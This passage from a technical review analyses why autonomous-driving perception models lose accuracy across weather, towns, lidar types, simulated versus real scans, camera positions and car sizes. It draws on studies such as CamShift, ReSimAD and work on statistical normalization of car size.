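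Sun and colleagues trained camera models on clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and its score (mIoU) is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The tracking score falls when a model misses objects, detects false ones or confuses their identities.

| Test condition | Segmentation (mIoU) | Object detection (mAP) | Tracking |
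|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day (as in training) | 83.6 | 46.9 | 56.2 |
| Overcast | 79.4 | 41.1 | 46.2 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 41.3 | 41.9 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 21.0 | 25.0 |
| Dawn or dusk | 60.8 | 37.3 | 44.7 |
| Night | 42.8 | 15.4 | 16.5 |

Night is the worst condition in every column, but whether rain or fog is worse depends on the task. Rain lowers segmentation scores by 29.0 points and fog by 21.2. Object detection drops 25.9 points in fog but only 5.6 in rain, about as much as under an overcast sky. Wet roads are probably hard for a model that must classify every patch of tarmac, whereas fog hides distant objects altogether. A team choosing between collecting rain and fog data would therefore choose differently for each task.

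Sun and colleagues compared the simulated effect of weather on detection and segmentation with results on BDD100K, a real dataset with weather labels, and found a similar trend. This suggests that the simulated order is roughly right for cameras. The sizes of the drops are mostly of historical interest, because the models are old and newer ones may cope better with rain or darkness.

The town is harder to treat as a single factor because results can vary widely with the new town chosen. Khanzada and Kwon changed only the town to isolate road layout and lane geometry. Their standard agent, trained in Town05 and Town06, completed 5.3% of its episodes in Town03 and 33.4% in Town04.

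Khanzada and Kwon trained a second agent in the same way, except that they randomly altered the brightness, contrast, sharpness and noise of its training images. It completed 29.5% of episodes in Town03 and 80.0% in Town04, where the gain over the standard agent was 46.6 percentage points. The alterations teach an agent nothing new about junctions or lanes, so this gain is hard to explain if layout was the only obstacle. The towns also look different, and the standard agent may have relied on the appearance of its training towns. The altered images may also have produced a better driver everywhere. Comparing the two agents in the training towns would help to distinguish these explanations.

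The agents also received no route instructions. The simulator judged success by whether the agent took the route's turns, but the agent only had its camera. With six fixed routes in each training town, an agent can learn to turn left at a particular junction because turning left there was rewarded. In a new town, it has no information about which turn is correct. Some of the failures may therefore be wrong guesses at junctions that the agent could have driven through. Giving every agent a left, right or straight command would remove this problem and better isolate the effect of layout.

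### From simulated to real lidar

The Michigan State thesis includes two real datasets, nuScenes (32-channel lidar) and adaScenes (recorded from a bus with a 128-channel lidar on top). The 32-channel CARLA model scores 94.1 mAP on its own test data and 11.5 on nuScenes. Although the simulated lidar and the nuScenes lidar both have 32 channels, this drop of 82.6 points is almost twice the largest drop caused by resolution (41.8 points, from 128 to 16 channels).

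Much of this drop would occur with any detector. Even a model trained on nuScenes scores only 50.1 on it, so the difficulty term is 43.9 points and the transfer loss is 38.6. The largest transfer loss between two simulated lidars is 30.4 points, when the 16-channel model is tested on 128 channels. The transfer loss is still larger for the move to real data than for any change of resolution, but by much less than the difference in total drops.

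The transfer loss also has causes other than unrealistic laser points. Yücedağ lists scenery as a second difference between the two datasets, since the simulated data show one invented town. The recording cars also have different shapes. CARLA did not distinguish cars from trucks and buses, or motorcycles from bicycles, so the labelling rules probably differ too.

On adaScenes, the 128-channel CARLA model reaches an AP of 50.6 for pedestrians, compared with 76.9 for the model trained on adaScenes. For cars, it reaches 4.6, compared with 54.3. Generally unrealistic laser points should affect both classes, so the near-total failure on cars alone suggests that vehicle shapes, sizes or labels contribute.

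Yücedağ tries to isolate the effect of simulation by adding and subtracting the drops for five pairs of datasets, assuming that each factor contributes a fixed amount, so that scenery, resolution and sensor placement cancel out. With the thesis's mAP values, the calculation gives a loss of 4.1 points from real to simulated data and 44.1 from simulated to real. This gap may be partly genuine, since the two moves are different tasks. But the calculation also assumes that going from 32 to 128 channels causes the same drop as going back, while the thesis's table gives drops of 0.7 and 11.7 points. The terms therefore don't cancel, and neither result is a reliable estimate of the effect of simulation.

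A simulator could still rank lidars correctly even if its absolute scores are wrong. One way to check is to test the detectors trained on real data on the four simulated lidars:

| Trained on | 16 channels | 32 channels | 64 channels | 128 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (32 channels) | 55.7 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 67.7 |
| adaScenes (128 channels) | 39.0 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 52.6 |

The pattern is the same as before, with a large loss at 16 channels and little change at 32 or more. Going from 32 to 16 channels, the nuScenes model loses 13.8 points, similar to the 16.9 lost by the 32-channel CARLA model. The losses differ more for denser lidars. Going from 128 to 16 channels, the adaScenes model loses 13.6 points and the CARLA model loses 41.8.

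Eskandar and colleagues thinned real KITTI scans, and their results provide a check on the simulated ones. Their PV-RCNN detector, trained on 64 lines, lost 23.5 points of car AP between 32 and 16 lines. The 64-channel CARLA model lost 24.2 points between the same two resolutions. The detectors and scoring rules differ, so the closeness of the match is partly luck, and a thinned scan isn't quite what a real 16-line lidar would record. But in both cases, going from 32 lines to 16 greatly reduced the accuracy of a detector trained on 64.

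The simulator is much less useful for choosing a training lidar when the detector will run on real scans. On nuScenes, the four CARLA models score 9.7, 11.5, 12.5 and 10.1 in order of increasing resolution. All four largely fail, and with only one training run each, these differences can't support a ranking.

### The same race, real and simulated

Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, removed the difference in scenes by simulating drives that had really happened. Their recordings come from autonomous race cars on an oval track in Las Vegas. Since every car logged its position by GPS, Huch and colleagues could replay the same movements in a simulator with a 3D model of the track, the same model of car and a virtual copy of the lidar. They used 6,000 scans of each kind, trained two detectors on each and repeated every training run five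 times. The average AP for PointRCNN, at an IoU threshold of 0.7, was as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on real scans | Tested on simulated scans |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 52.0 | 62.5 |
| Simulated scans | 38.2 | 96.8 |

The detector trained in simulation drops by 58.6 points on real scans, of which 44.9 are the difficulty term and 13.7 are transfer loss. This transfer loss, measured with matched scenes, is about a third of the 38.6 points reported in the thesis. The two figures come from different detectors, objects and scoring rules, so their difference doesn't measure the effect of scene content. But it suggests that scene content accounts for a good part of the loss that studies with unmatched datasets attribute to simulation.

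A detector trained on real scans can also score higher in simulation than on real scans from its own domain, as PointRCNN does here and the nuScenes model does in the thesis (the adaScenes model does not). Simulated scans are cleaner, and in the race data they average more points per car (251, versus 219 in real scans). A good score in simulation is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on the road.

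The real data is difficult partly because of its labels. Huch and colleagues generated them from GPS positions that were not synchronised with the lidar, and in one frame the box sits about 0.8 m too far back. The race car is 4.88 m long, so a perfect prediction would overlap that box with an IoU of 0.72, barely enough to count as a correct detection. The simulated labels have no such timing errors. If the errors in the real labels had a consistent direction, a detector trained on them would learn that offset and score higher on the real test set, and this advantage would appear as transfer loss.

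The loss also depends on distance. Between 33 and 67 m, detectors trained on real scans and those trained on simulated scans performed almost identically on real scans. The gap appeared only at closer and longer range. Huch and colleagues looked for causes by overlaying the laser points from many scans of the car. The real points were noisier, and some were missing on dark surfaces such as tyres, so the researchers tested the effects of noise and missing points separately.

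Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm to the simulated distances raised the AP on real scans from 38.2 to 41.6 and closed about a quarter of the gap. Deleting 20% of the simulated points at random made the result slightly worse. Deleting more points where the real scans were sparser, mainly far away, did no better. Missing points may be unimportant, or the deletions may not have imitated them well enough, because real lidars lose points on particular materials and at particular angles.

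Huch and colleagues also measured how similar the point clouds were without using a detector. One common measure, the Chamfer distance, is based on the gap between each point and its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. By this measure, deleting points made the simulated scans more realistic, but detectors trained on the thinned scans did slightly worse, so the measure alone would have been a misleading guide to which scans train better detectors. The Chamfer distance is sensitive to stray points, and the thinned scans have fewer of them.

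### Which lidar effects matter

In the same year, Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, tested many more physical effects, using recordings of ordinary traffic. They recorded twenty 20-second drives on a Californian highway and rebuilt each one in simulation, with every vehicle following its recorded path. They then ran a complete driving system, without retraining it, on the real scans and then on the simulated ones, and compared its outputs. If the simulation were perfect, the system would detect the same objects and plan the same path both times.

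To find out what the simulation lacked, Manivasagam and colleagues corrected one kind of error at a time by copying information from the matching real scan. They removed simulated points where the real lidar had received no return. They added echoes, which occur when one laser pulse reflects off several surfaces, and other stray points. They also replaced wrong distances with the real ones, which corrects for noise as well as for errors in the simulated objects' shapes and materials. Detection agreement is the AP when the system's detections on real scans are used as the correct answers. The planning gap is the distance between the positions planned from the real and simulated scans for five seconds ahead.

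| Correction | Detection agreement | Planning gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 3.22 |
| Remove points without a real return | 0.75 | 3.30 |
| Add echoes | 0.79 | 2.71 |
| Add stray points | 0.81 | 3.21 |
| Correct distances | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| Remove points and correct distances | 0.93 | 0.92 |

(The paper's text attributes the 0.81 result to echoes. The order of its columns, and its remark that stray points don't reduce the planning gap, fit the assignment above.)

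Correcting distances is the most effective single change. Removing points on its own makes the result slightly worse, but once the distances are right, it cuts the remaining planning gap from 1.80 to 0.92 m. This may explain the failed deletions in the race-car study, since even a perfect imitation of missing points can look useless while the shapes are still wrong. A poor result from a test that changes one factor therefore doesn't prove that the factor is unimportant.

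Echoes make up only about 5% of the input points, but adding them reduces the planning gap by half a metre. Adding stray points improves detection more than adding echoes does, but does not change the planning gap.

The lidar's scanning process was just as important. A spinning lidar takes about a tenth of a second per turn, and a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 3 m in that time, so real scans show moving vehicles stretched, squeezed or displaced. When Manivasagam and colleagues froze the other vehicles during each turn, detection agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.49 and the planning gap grew to about 4.6 m. Ignoring the movement of the lidar's own car made hardly any difference, probably because the driving system already corrects for it. Replacing the real sensor's uneven beam spacing with even spacing lowered detection agreement from 0.77 to 0.73.

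Manivasagam and colleagues list CARLA among the simulators that don't model how vehicles move during a scan. All four simulated lidars in the thesis share this omission, so it can't distort the comparison between them much. It may contribute to the losses on real scans, though less at city speeds than on a highway, and not at all for parked cars.

The vehicle models also matter, but they affect detection and planning differently. Manivasagam and colleagues normally built their simulated vehicles from real laser scans. Replacing these with models made by 3D artists lowered detection agreement from 0.77 to 0.68 and increased the planning gap from 3.22 to 3.41 m. Using a mixture of artists' models and selected scanned vehicles lowered detection agreement less, to 0.72, and reduced the planning gap to 3.06 m. Manivasagam and colleagues suggest that the mixture more accurately represents the vehicles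 directly ahead and behind, which affect the planned path most.

Comparing average scores would have missed some of these effects. When Manivasagam and colleagues added both echoes and stray points, detection agreement rose from 0.77 to 0.83, but the difference between the system's AP on real and simulated scans grew slightly, from 0.047 to 0.056. A detector can score the same on both while making different mistakes. Before trusting a simulated ranking, an investigator should therefore compare the detections scene by scene, which requires matched recordings. This comparison works only in open loop, because no real scan exists once the simulated car leaves its recorded path.

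## Re-rendering recorded drives with different sensors

The race-car study kept its scenes fixed by simulating drives that had really happened. An investigator with real recordings can do something similar through re-simulation, which computes what a different sensor would have recorded on the same drives. The streets and traffic stay the same, and only the sensor changes.

One family of methods edits the recorded measurements directly, usually by deleting lidar points. The other uses the whole drive to build a 3D model of the scene and then records that model with a virtual sensor. Both add errors, which can be larger than the effect under study.

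### Editing a lidar scan

To imitate a coarser lidar, an investigator uses vertical angle to group each scan's points by beam, then deletes some of the beams. They also delete points beyond the coarser lidar's range or field of view. This takes little compute, and every remaining point is a real measurement with real noise.

To imitate another lidar, a re-rendered scan must match its beam spacing as well as its number of beams. KITTI's 64 beams cover about 27 degrees vertically. The nuScenes lidar's 32 beams cover about 41 degrees, according to the lidar re-simulation study *ReSimAD* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2023). If the beams are evenly spaced, the gaps are 0.43 degrees in KITTI and 1.33 degrees in nuScenes. About seven KITTI beams would hit a car 1.5 m tall and 30 m away, but only two nuScenes beams would. Deleting every second KITTI beam matches the nuScenes count of 32 but leaves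 three or four beams on the car, so the thinned scan understates the effect of switching to the nuScenes lidar. Deleting two of every three beams gets the spacing about right but can't supply the beams that the nuScenes lidar sends above or below KITTI's field of view.

Thinning can also only make scans sparser. Suppose a detector trained on nuScenes does badly on KITTI. Thinning the KITTI scans to the nuScenes beam pattern approximates what the nuScenes lidar would have recorded in the same scenes, which gives the restore-one effect of beam density. For a detector trained on KITTI and tested on nuScenes, thinning gives only the change-one effect, because the restore-one effect would require denser scans of Boston and Singapore than nuScenes contains.

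Resampling can make a scan denser by interpolating between neighbouring beams. This works on smooth surfaces such as car doors, but it can't recover a small object that fell between two beams, and at the edge of a car it may put points in the air between the car and the wall behind it. Neither thinning nor resampling can simulate a lidar mounted elsewhere on the car, because the scan has no points on surfaces that were hidden from the original position.

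### Rebuilding the scene

When a camera moves, nearby objects shift in the image more than distant ones, so rendering a new view requires the scene's 3D shape. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Gather all the images from the drive, the camera positions and, if available, the lidar points.
2. Separate moving objects from the static street, often using their labelled boxes.
3. Fit a 3D model until it reproduces the recorded images.
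4. Render the original views and compare them with the recordings.
5. Render the views of the new sensors.

A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores the scene in a neural network that gives the density and colour at any point in space. The renderer computes each pixel by adding up the colours along its line of sight. Gaussian splatting stores the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs and projects them onto the image, which is usually much faster.

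Neither can recover a surface that no camera saw, such as the far side of a parked van. Quality also falls as the new camera moves away from the old ones. In *Sensor2Sensor*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Gaussian splatting to rebuild about 100,000 ten-second scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. They note that rendering works best near the original camera positions.

They used these scenes to train a generative model that converts dashcam video into the output of Waymo's eight cameras and lidar. Such a model fills areas the dashcam didn't capture with plausible content. That may be acceptable for producing more test scenarios, but it is a problem for attribution, because an invented kerb or car means that the scene's content has changed along with the sensor.

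Step 4 doesn't check the new views, which are the ones that matter. A real camera at the new position would provide a check. The dataset *WayveScenes101* (2024) reserves its front camera for this purpose. That camera is about 0.9 m from one forward-facing side camera and 1.2 m from the other. In a simulator, an investigator can put a camera anywhere, so they can compare the rendered view with the true one and measure how much the rendering errors affect a detector.

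### A test with a known answer

Embacher and colleagues built CamShift in CARLA to do both. They mounted two sets of six cameras on one simulated car and recorded with both at once. One set had camera positions typical of an SUV, and the other imitated a subcompact, with cameras 50 cm lower, 90 cm closer together from front to back and 20 cm closer from side to side. The lenses, resolution, traffic and weather were identical. The dataset has 700 training scenes and 150 validation scenes from other towns.

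Embacher and colleagues trained six detectors on the SUV images and tested them on the subcompact images. mAP dropped by an average of 22.0 points, of which 18.5 were transfer loss. The other 3.5 points or so came from the subcompact views being harder, probably because other cars block more of the view from a lower camera.

They then fitted a NeRF to each SUV drive, which took about 90 minutes per scene, and rendered the drives from the subcompact's camera positions. Detectors trained on these re-rendered images scored 10.7 points higher on the true subcompact images than detectors trained on the original SUV images, so re-rendering recovered 58% of the average transfer loss.

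In an ordinary study, an investigator might conclude that camera position caused 58% of the loss and look for the other 42% elsewhere. In CamShift there is nothing else to find. Camera position is the only difference, so a perfect tool would recover everything, and the shortfall measures the tool's error. That error varies greatly between detectors:

| Detector | Transfer loss | Points recovered | Share recovered |
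|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 16.4 | 13.4 | 82% |
| StreamPETR | 35.4 | 27.5 | 78% |
| PETR | 28.7 | 20.2 | 70% |
| BEVFormer-S | 7.8 | 1.8 | 23% |
| BEVFormer | 10.3 | 1.3 | 13% |
| BEVDet | 12.5 | 0.1 | 1% |

Changing the camera position lowers BEVDet's score by 12.5 points, but an investigator who looked only at the last row would conclude that it has no effect.

### The control re-rendering

A control re-rendering can reveal this kind of mistake. The investigator re-renders the drives with their original sensors, trains on the result and tests on original images. Since the sensor hasn't changed, any loss comes from the re-rendering tool. When Embacher and colleagues did this for the SUV cameras, BEVDet lost 19.6 points of mAP, falling from 44.2 to 24.6, while the other five detectors lost between 3.9 and 5.6.

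BEVDet's low recovery therefore reflects severe damage from the tool. The two BEVFormer variants lose only 4.1 and 4.9 points to the tool, about as much as DETR3D does, but they had just 7.8 and 10.3 points to recover. An error of 5 points barely affects the result for StreamPETR, which lost 35.4 points, but it can hide most of a small effect. A low recovery therefore shows that a factor is small only if the control loss is much smaller than the effect the investigator wants to rule out.

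One possible correction is to add the control loss back to the points recovered. CamShift shows how well this works, because the correct answer is always 100% of the transfer loss:

| Detector | Points recovered | Control loss | Sum as share of transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 13.4 | 3.9 | 105% |
| StreamPETR | 27.5 | 4.5 | 90% |
| PETR | 20.2 | 5.6 | 90% |
| BEVFormer-S | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76% |
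| BEVFormer | 1.3 | 4.9 | 60% |
| BEVDet | 0.1 | 19.6 | 158% |

The correction brings five of the detectors closer to the right answer but overshoots badly for BEVDet. It assumes that the tool does equal damage in the original and new views. The new views were less faithful, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.5 decibels compared with 28.4 for the original views, which probably explains why the correction is still too small for four detectors. It is too large for BEVDet because the tool lowered that detector's score by 19.6 points in the original view but only 12.4 in the new one. The correction is a useful check when the control loss is small, but no correction is reliable when that loss exceeds the effect itself.

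Embacher and colleagues don't explain BEVDet's fall, but another of their tests narrows down the cause. When they trained and tested BEVDet on re-rendered SUV images, it scored 38.3, which is 5.9 points below its score with original images throughout. The other detectors lost 3.2 to 5.7 points in the same comparison, so the re-rendered images contain nearly as much usable information for BEVDet as for the others. BEVDet loses the remaining 13.7 points only when it moves from re-rendered to original images, and none of the other detectors loses more than 1.3 points in that move.

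BEVDet seems to rely on some property of the rendered images that the originals lack. That property may be fine texture, since BEVDet has to estimate depth from the image before it can place anything in 3D. A bad training run is unlikely to explain this, because the same pattern appears with the subcompact images, where BEVDet scores 38.4 on re-rendered images and 29.5 on originals.

This suggests a different design for detectors like BEVDet, with re-rendered images in both training and testing. The investigator would train one detector on re-rendered SUV views and another on re-rendered subcompact views, then test both on re-rendered subcompact views. All the images would share the tool's typical look, so its effect would largely cancel out. Embacher and colleagues didn't run this test on the detector trained on re-rendered SUV views, so CamShift's results don't yet show how well the design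 works.

The measured recovery also depends on the metric. Embacher and colleagues measured how far detected objects were from their true positions. For BEVDet, this error rose from 0.62 to 1.05 m when the cameras changed, and training on re-rendered views reduced it to 0.77 m, recovering 65% of the loss. By this measure, recovery ranges from 50% for BEVFormer to 97% for StreamPETR. The error covers only objects that the detector found, so BEVDet probably placed those objects more accurately but missed more of the others or raised more false alarms.

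### Why some detectors tolerate a moved camera

The six detectors differ in how they combine several camera images into one set of 3D boxes. BEVDet estimates a depth for each part of the image and uses it to project the image features onto a grid of the ground. BEVFormer starts from a fixed grid. For each cell, it uses the known camera positions to calculate where that spot appears in the images, and collects features from around there. DETR3D, PETR and StreamPETR start with a list of guesses about where objects might be and refine them using the images, without a grid.

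BEVFormer and its single-frame variant, BEVFormer-S, were the most robust, both from SUV to subcompact and from subcompact to SUV. Averaged over the two directions, they lost 7.2 points, compared with 15.6 for BEVDet, 18.0 for DETR3D, 32.7 for PETR and 37.3 for StreamPETR. Embacher and colleagues suggest that BEVFormer benefits from its fixed grid, while the refinement steps in the gridless detectors adapt too closely to the training cameras. They think PETR makes this worse by adding an encoding of 3D position to its image features.

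These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately. The detectors also differ in input resolution. DETR3D and the BEVFormers received images of 1600 × 900 pixels, while PETR, StreamPETR and BEVDet received 1408 × 512. Resolution alone can't explain the results, because DETR3D lost much more than BEVFormer at the same resolution. To test the role of the grid, an investigator would have to change only that part of one detector.

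The ranking may also depend on how the cameras change. CamShift moves them but keeps their lenses. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) widened the comparison to 14 camera rigs, all recording the same CARLA scenes. Five of the rigs are variants of one base rig that change only the cameras' position, direction, field of view or number. The study doesn't include BEVFormer. Its detectors are weak even on their home rigs, with average mAP between 9 and 16 out of 100, so it reports losses relative to each detector's home-rig score.

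When the field of view changed, BEVDet, PETR and a third detector, BEVFusion, failed almost completely. BEVDet's moderate loss in CamShift therefore doesn't mean that it tolerates new cameras in general.

Bader and colleagues also looked for a formula that predicts the loss from the geometry of two rigs. The formula is a weighted sum of the differences in position, direction and field of view, plus a penalty if the number of cameras differs. They chose the weights to fit the losses on the base rig and its variants, then tested the formula on other rigs. Position received by far the largest weight, and they conclude that it is the main cause of the losses.

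The weights are hard to compare, though, because the formula uses raw differences in different units, so a factor with a small weight can still be very influential. If the field of view is in degrees, as a related formula in the paper implies, going from 65 to 90 degrees adds 25 × 0.227 = 5.7 to BEVDet's predicted distance, before the overall scaling. The weight for position is 2.427 per metre, so the position would have to shift by 2.3 m to add as much.

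Bader and colleagues also removed each term in turn and checked how well the formula ranked the losses on the other rigs, which avoids the problem of units. Without field of view, the rank correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.33 for BEVDet and from 0.73 to 0.33 for BEVFusion. Removing position hardly affected either. For PETR, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.22 without position and barely changed without field of view. This agrees with PETR's heavy losses in CamShift, where only the positions changed. Which part of a camera change matters most therefore seems to depend on the detector.

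### Real drives from other camera positions

Re-rendering real drives is harder to check, because usually no recording exists from the new position. In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) trained models on real drives and tested them in DRIVE Sim, a realistic simulator from NVIDIA. The models used a single front camera to map the area around the car, and the team scored each map by its overlap (IoU) with the true map.

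Klinghoffer and colleagues began with a purely simulated experiment in CARLA, training two models on one camera position and testing them on many others. LSS, which projects image features outwards as BEVDet does, was relatively insensitive to camera height, which they attribute to the way it sums features vertically. CVT, which learns the link between image and map, was more sensitive to height. Both models did badly when the camera was tilted or turned.

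For the real drives, they estimated the depth of each pixel, turned the image into a 3D mesh and rendered it from the new position. They then trained CVT with 25%, 50% or 100% re-rendered images and originals for the rest. The table shows the best of the three for each camera change. It also shows an experiment without re-rendering, in which they did not change the model or images but gave the model the old camera position instead of the new one. With the camera unmoved, the IoU was 0.170.

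| Camera change | Original model | Original model, old camera position as input | Trained with re-rendered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt −10° | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Tilt −5° | 0.037 | 0.141 | 0.161 |
| Tilt +5° | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.173 |
| Depth 1.5 m | 0.017 | 0.156 | 0.174 |
| Height 0.2 m | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
| Height 0.8 m | 0.003 | 0.170 | 0.214 |

The middle column is the most informative for attribution. Raising the camera by 0.8 m made the model's output nearly useless, but giving the model the old height as input brought the score back to 0.170. Almost all the loss in that case therefore came from a height value the model had never received in training, not from the changed image. Averaged over the six changes, supplying the old camera position recovered 73% of the loss. For a model like CVT, camera viewpoint is therefore two shift factors, the image and the position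 data that come with it. An investigator can separate them in an afternoon without rendering anything.

The apparently complete recovery in the last column probably overstates the effect of re-rendering. Klinghoffer and colleagues picked the best of three models by test score. The 0.170 baseline also comes from the original camera position, and a model trained on real images from the new position might score higher. In their CARLA experiment, models trained for higher cameras scored better, which may help explain the 0.214.

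Models trained on a mixture also did better than those trained only on re-rendered images, most likely because the rendering introduced artefacts, whose effect the original images may have reduced. Training on a mixture is sensible for a company that wants the best model, but it makes attribution harder because the gain then depends on the mixture as well as the viewpoint. A control that used the same mixture, but with the re-rendered images generated from the original viewpoint, would separate the two effects.

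### Real drives with another lidar

In *ReSimAD*, Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to lidar. They merged the scans of each Waymo drive, removed the moving objects and fitted a continuous surface to the remaining points. They loaded this surface into CARLA, added vehicle models that followed the recorded paths, and scanned everything with a virtual copy of the target dataset's lidar. Unlike thinning, this method can simulate a denser scan or a different lidar position, but surfaces that were outside the original lidars' field of view or too far away come out as holes or artefacts.

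Zhang and colleagues compared this with two simpler kinds of training data, both using CARLA's own streets. One has a generic 32-beam lidar and the other the target's lidar. The scores are PV-RCNN's 3D AP for cars on real target scans. ONCE is a dataset recorded in China with a 40-beam lidar.

| Training data | KITTI | nuScenes | ONCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo only | 22.0 | 17.8 | 39.1 |
| CARLA streets, generic lidar | 34.2 | 12.3 | 32.1 |
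| CARLA streets, target's lidar | 40.8 | 15.4 | 35.8 |
| Rebuilt Waymo streets, target's lidar | 58.4 | 21.3 | 48.6 |
| Real target data | 82.5 | 38.6 | 80.0 |

The rebuilt drives close 60% of the gap on KITTI, 17% on nuScenes and 23% on ONCE. These figures don't isolate the share of the transfer loss caused by the lidar, because Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the vehicle sizes to match each target. Wang and colleagues had concluded that car size was the main cause of failures between KITTI and American datasets. The 60% on KITTI therefore combines the effects of at least the lidar and car size, and may also include the effect of the new vehicle models.

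Comparing the two rows with CARLA streets comes closer to isolating the lidar's effect, since they differ mainly in beam count and vertical field of view. Switching to the target's lidar adds 6.6 points on KITTI, 3.1 on nuScenes and 3.7 on ONCE. Replacing CARLA's streets with rebuilt ones then adds 17.6, 6.0 and 12.8, so scenery seems to matter more than the lidar. With a newer detector, PV-RCNN++, the scenery gain is larger only on KITTI. The lidar adds 12.5 points on nuScenes and the scenery 4.2, while on ONCE the lidar adds 11.4 and the scenery 9.8.

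The amount of re-simulated data can also change the conclusion. With a lighter detector and nuScenes as the target, 5,000 re-simulated scans lowered the 3D AP from 15.1 to 9.3, while 20,000 raised it to 18.9. An investigator who stopped at 5,000 would have concluded that matching the target's lidar hurts detection.

Zhang and colleagues ran a partial control. They scanned the rebuilt drives with Waymo's own lidar, compared the result with the real scans, and kept the 146 drives that matched best. This removes bad reconstructions, some of them very bad. But it compares only the positions of points, and in the race-car study, better agreement between points did not produce better detectors. A control for attribution would be to train a detector on the drives re-scanned with Waymo's lidar and test it on real Waymo scans. To isolate the lidar's effect, the investigator would then re-scan the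 same drives with the target's lidar and leave the vehicle models and their sizes unchanged.

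## Swapping object sizes and scene content between datasets

A counterfactual swap replaces one property of the scene, the labels or the model's output with its value from the other domain and keeps everything else fixed. It differs from re-rendering, which changes the sensor and keeps the scene. The swapped property can range from average car length to the look of a whole city. An investigator can swap car sizes exactly, but swapping appearance requires an image generator, which may change other things too.

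### Three corrections for car size

Most of the transferred detectors' failures on KITTI were cars that they had found but boxed badly. To see how much of this came from the size of the boxes, Wang and colleagues corrected the sizes in three ways:

- True sizes: each predicted box that overlapped a labelled car by an IoU above 0.2 took on that car's labelled length, width and height. The heading and the centre of the base stayed where the detector had put them.
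- Statistical normalization: they took the difference between the average target car and the average source car, which from KITTI to Waymo is 0.91 m in length, 0.49 m in width and 0.26 m in height. They added it to every labelled car in the source scenes, stretched the laser points inside each old box to fit the new one, and trained the detector further on the altered scenes.
- Output transformation: they added the same difference to every predicted box, without further training.

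For the KITTI-trained PointRCNN on nearby, unobstructed Waymo cars, the results were as follows:

| Correction | 3D AP | Share of transfer loss recovered | Bird's-eye AP | Share of transfer loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | – | 45.2 | – |
| True sizes | 77.1 | 89% | 90.3 | 100% |
| Statistical normalization | 53.3 | 56% | 84.6 | 88% |
| Output transformation | 16.2 | 6% | 86.1 | 91% |
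| (Trained on Waymo) | 85.3 | – | 90.1 | – |

Car size seems to explain 6%, 56% or 89% of the same loss in 3D, depending on the correction, but the three estimates are nearly equal in bird's-eye view.

The output transformation probably does poorly in 3D because its boxes have the wrong height. The bird's-eye view leaves out only the vertical direction, so the corrected boxes must have either the wrong height or the wrong vertical position. Position can't be the main problem, because the true-size correction left each box's base in place and still reached 77.1. Wang and colleagues explain that larger cars leave larger patterns of points, so the detector's predictions already move part of the way towards the target sizes, and adding the full difference overshoots.

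If the detector already predicts the correct height for an average Waymo car, 1.79 m, the correction makes the box 2.05 m tall. Its footprint must then overlap the true one by almost 0.8, instead of 0.7, for the car to count as found. From KITTI to Lyft, the output transformation also raises the bird's-eye AP, from 81.7 to 88.2, but cuts the 3D AP from 51.8 to 23.5. Adding only the differences in length and width would test this explanation.

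Statistical normalization avoids the overshoot because the detector relearns how points relate to box size. But it matches only the average size, and the stretched cars keep the number of laser points they had in KITTI. The extra training may also change the score by itself. Wang and colleagues compare the retrained detector with the original, so a useful control would be to train the original for just as long on unaltered KITTI scenes.

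The true-size correction has the opposite weakness. It uses the label of every car, so it also removes size errors that have nothing to do with the change of domain. Detectors trained on the target make such errors too, as their own scores with true sizes show:

| Target | KITTI-trained | KITTI-trained, true sizes | Target-trained | Target-trained, true sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 |
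| nuScenes | 13.3 | 33.5 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
| Lyft | 51.8 | 74.8 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Waymo | 11.9 | 77.1 | 85.3 | 86.2 |

On Argoverse, the KITTI detector with true sizes beats the detector trained on Argoverse, so size would explain 126% of the transfer loss. If both detectors get true sizes, the loss shrinks from 30.1 to 11.6 points, and the share is a more believable 61%. The same adjustment lowers the share on nuScenes from 81% to 48%. On Waymo the share barely changes, from 89% to 88%, so its large size is not an artefact of the method.

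None of the three corrections measures the restore-one effect of car size. Measuring it would require shrinking the cars in Waymo's test scenes to KITTI's average size and running the unchanged KITTI detector on them. Wang and colleagues' car-resizing procedure could produce such scenes, but they used it only on training data.

### Car size or box size

Wang and colleagues conclude that car size explains most of the transfer loss. Their results support this much more strongly for pairs that include KITTI than for the rest. Across the eight pairs with KITTI as source or target, statistical normalization recovers an average of 24.6 of the 49.3 points lost in transfer. Across the twelve pairs among the other four datasets, which come mostly from American cities, it recovers an average of 1.4 of 25.5 points, and six of the twelve scores fall.

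One would expect a smaller gain where the cars are similar in size. But these pairs still lose 25.5 points on average, so something other than average car size must be causing most of that loss.

True sizes still add an average of 18.1 points on the same twelve pairs. The average nuScenes and Lyft cars differ by no more than 9 cm in any dimension, yet true sizes raise the nuScenes detector's 3D AP on Lyft from 38.2 to 65.2. Errors in predicted size are therefore weak evidence that the cars differ. Most of the 22 points that this detector still loses must come from boxes placed too high or too low, since its bird's-eye score was already close to that of the Lyft-trained detector.

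In the transfer from Waymo to Lyft, the output transformation raises the 3D AP from 74.5 to 85.3, recovering 84% of the transfer loss. The correction narrows the boxes by 20 cm. But Lyft recorded in Palo Alto and Waymo partly in neighboring Mountain View, and it's hard to believe that cars in the two towns differ in width by that much.

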